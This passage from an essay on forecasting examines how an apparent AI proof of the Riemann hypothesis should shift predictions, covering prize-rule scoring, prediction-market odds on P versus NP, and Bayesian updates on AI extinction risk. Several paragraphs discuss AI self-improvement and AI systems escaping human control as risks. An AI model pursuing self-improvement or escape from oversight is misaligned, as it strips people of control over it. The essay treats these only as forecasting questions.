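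The panellists' written explanations can help readers separate good reasons from bad ones. Many of those with low forecasts relied on the prize rules, and they were right. Others wrongly argued that the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" beyond current AI systems. Scores don't reflect this difference, because they depend only on the number each panellist gave.

Traders may have overlooked the rules too. According to Octagon AI, a market in April 2026 put the chance that the next prize would be awarded before 2028 at 16%. That could happen only if a journal had published the winning solution by the end of 2025. The price is hard to explain unless traders had an older paper in mind or confused solving a problem with winning the prize.

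The amount of human help also complicates scoring. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. This easily meets LEAP's standard of substantial assistance, but may not meet Metaculus' requirement that the AI operate independently. More than a year earlier, traders on the Manifold market had asked how much human help its creator would allow.

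Even simpler questions about AI and mathematics can have this problem. On the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), a forecaster describes predicting in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer the prediction seemed clearly wrong, but on closer inspection the answer was more ambiguous. Organisers could avoid much of this by asking separate questions about the announcement, the proof check, publication and the prize. The first two would soon show whether people had misjudged the technology, and the others would show how well they understood the institutions.

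### What other forecasts should change

The Riemann proof is strong evidence against the view that AI cannot do the most difficult original mathematics. How far it should change other forecasts depends on how closely they are connected to it. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the probability implied by real-money markets that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. P versus NP is another Millennium Prize problem, about whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

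Moving from 5% to 50% means multiplying the odds by 19. If the proof was the only new evidence, traders were treating it as 19 times as likely in a world where somebody will soon settle P versus NP as in one where nobody will. Mowshowitz considers the new price an overreaction, though he also thinks 5% was too low. He adds that the prices for later deadlines, such as 2030 and 2035, were too low to be consistent with the new one.

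Häggström thinks the proof matters most for what it suggests about AI research, because skill at mathematics has much in common with skill at developing AI. If AI systems can soon improve themselves, he expects a severe risk of extinction. One reply is that the Riemann hypothesis may have been easier than people thought. Nate Soares, who also warns about AI risk, accepts this but points out that finding much better AI algorithms could also be easier than expected.

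Soares's answer is reasonable for tasks like mathematics, where an AI system can easily check its own results. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about anything that can be definitively tested, which probably includes much of AI research. This reasoning applies less well to whether AI systems would escape human control or whether governments would respond in time, because nobody can run millions of quick, harmless trials of either.

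The calculation for extinction is the same as for P versus NP, but the ratio is much harder to estimate. If the proof was twice as likely in a world heading for AI-caused extinction as in one that isn't, a forecast of 3% should rise to 5.8%, and one of 0.38% should rise to 0.76%. If it was only 10% more likely, 3% should rise to 3.3%. We cannot tell from the proof which ratio is right, and applying the same ratio to both forecasts leaves the worried forecaster's probability about eight times the sceptic's.

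The proof doesn't show that worried forecasters are better at predicting AI either. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave a probability twice as high as the concerned group's that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, so the 2026 results favour the sceptics by two to one on that question. Members of either group who now change their forecasts of catastrophe would also need to explain what they failed to consider in 2023, when they expected such progress to make little difference.
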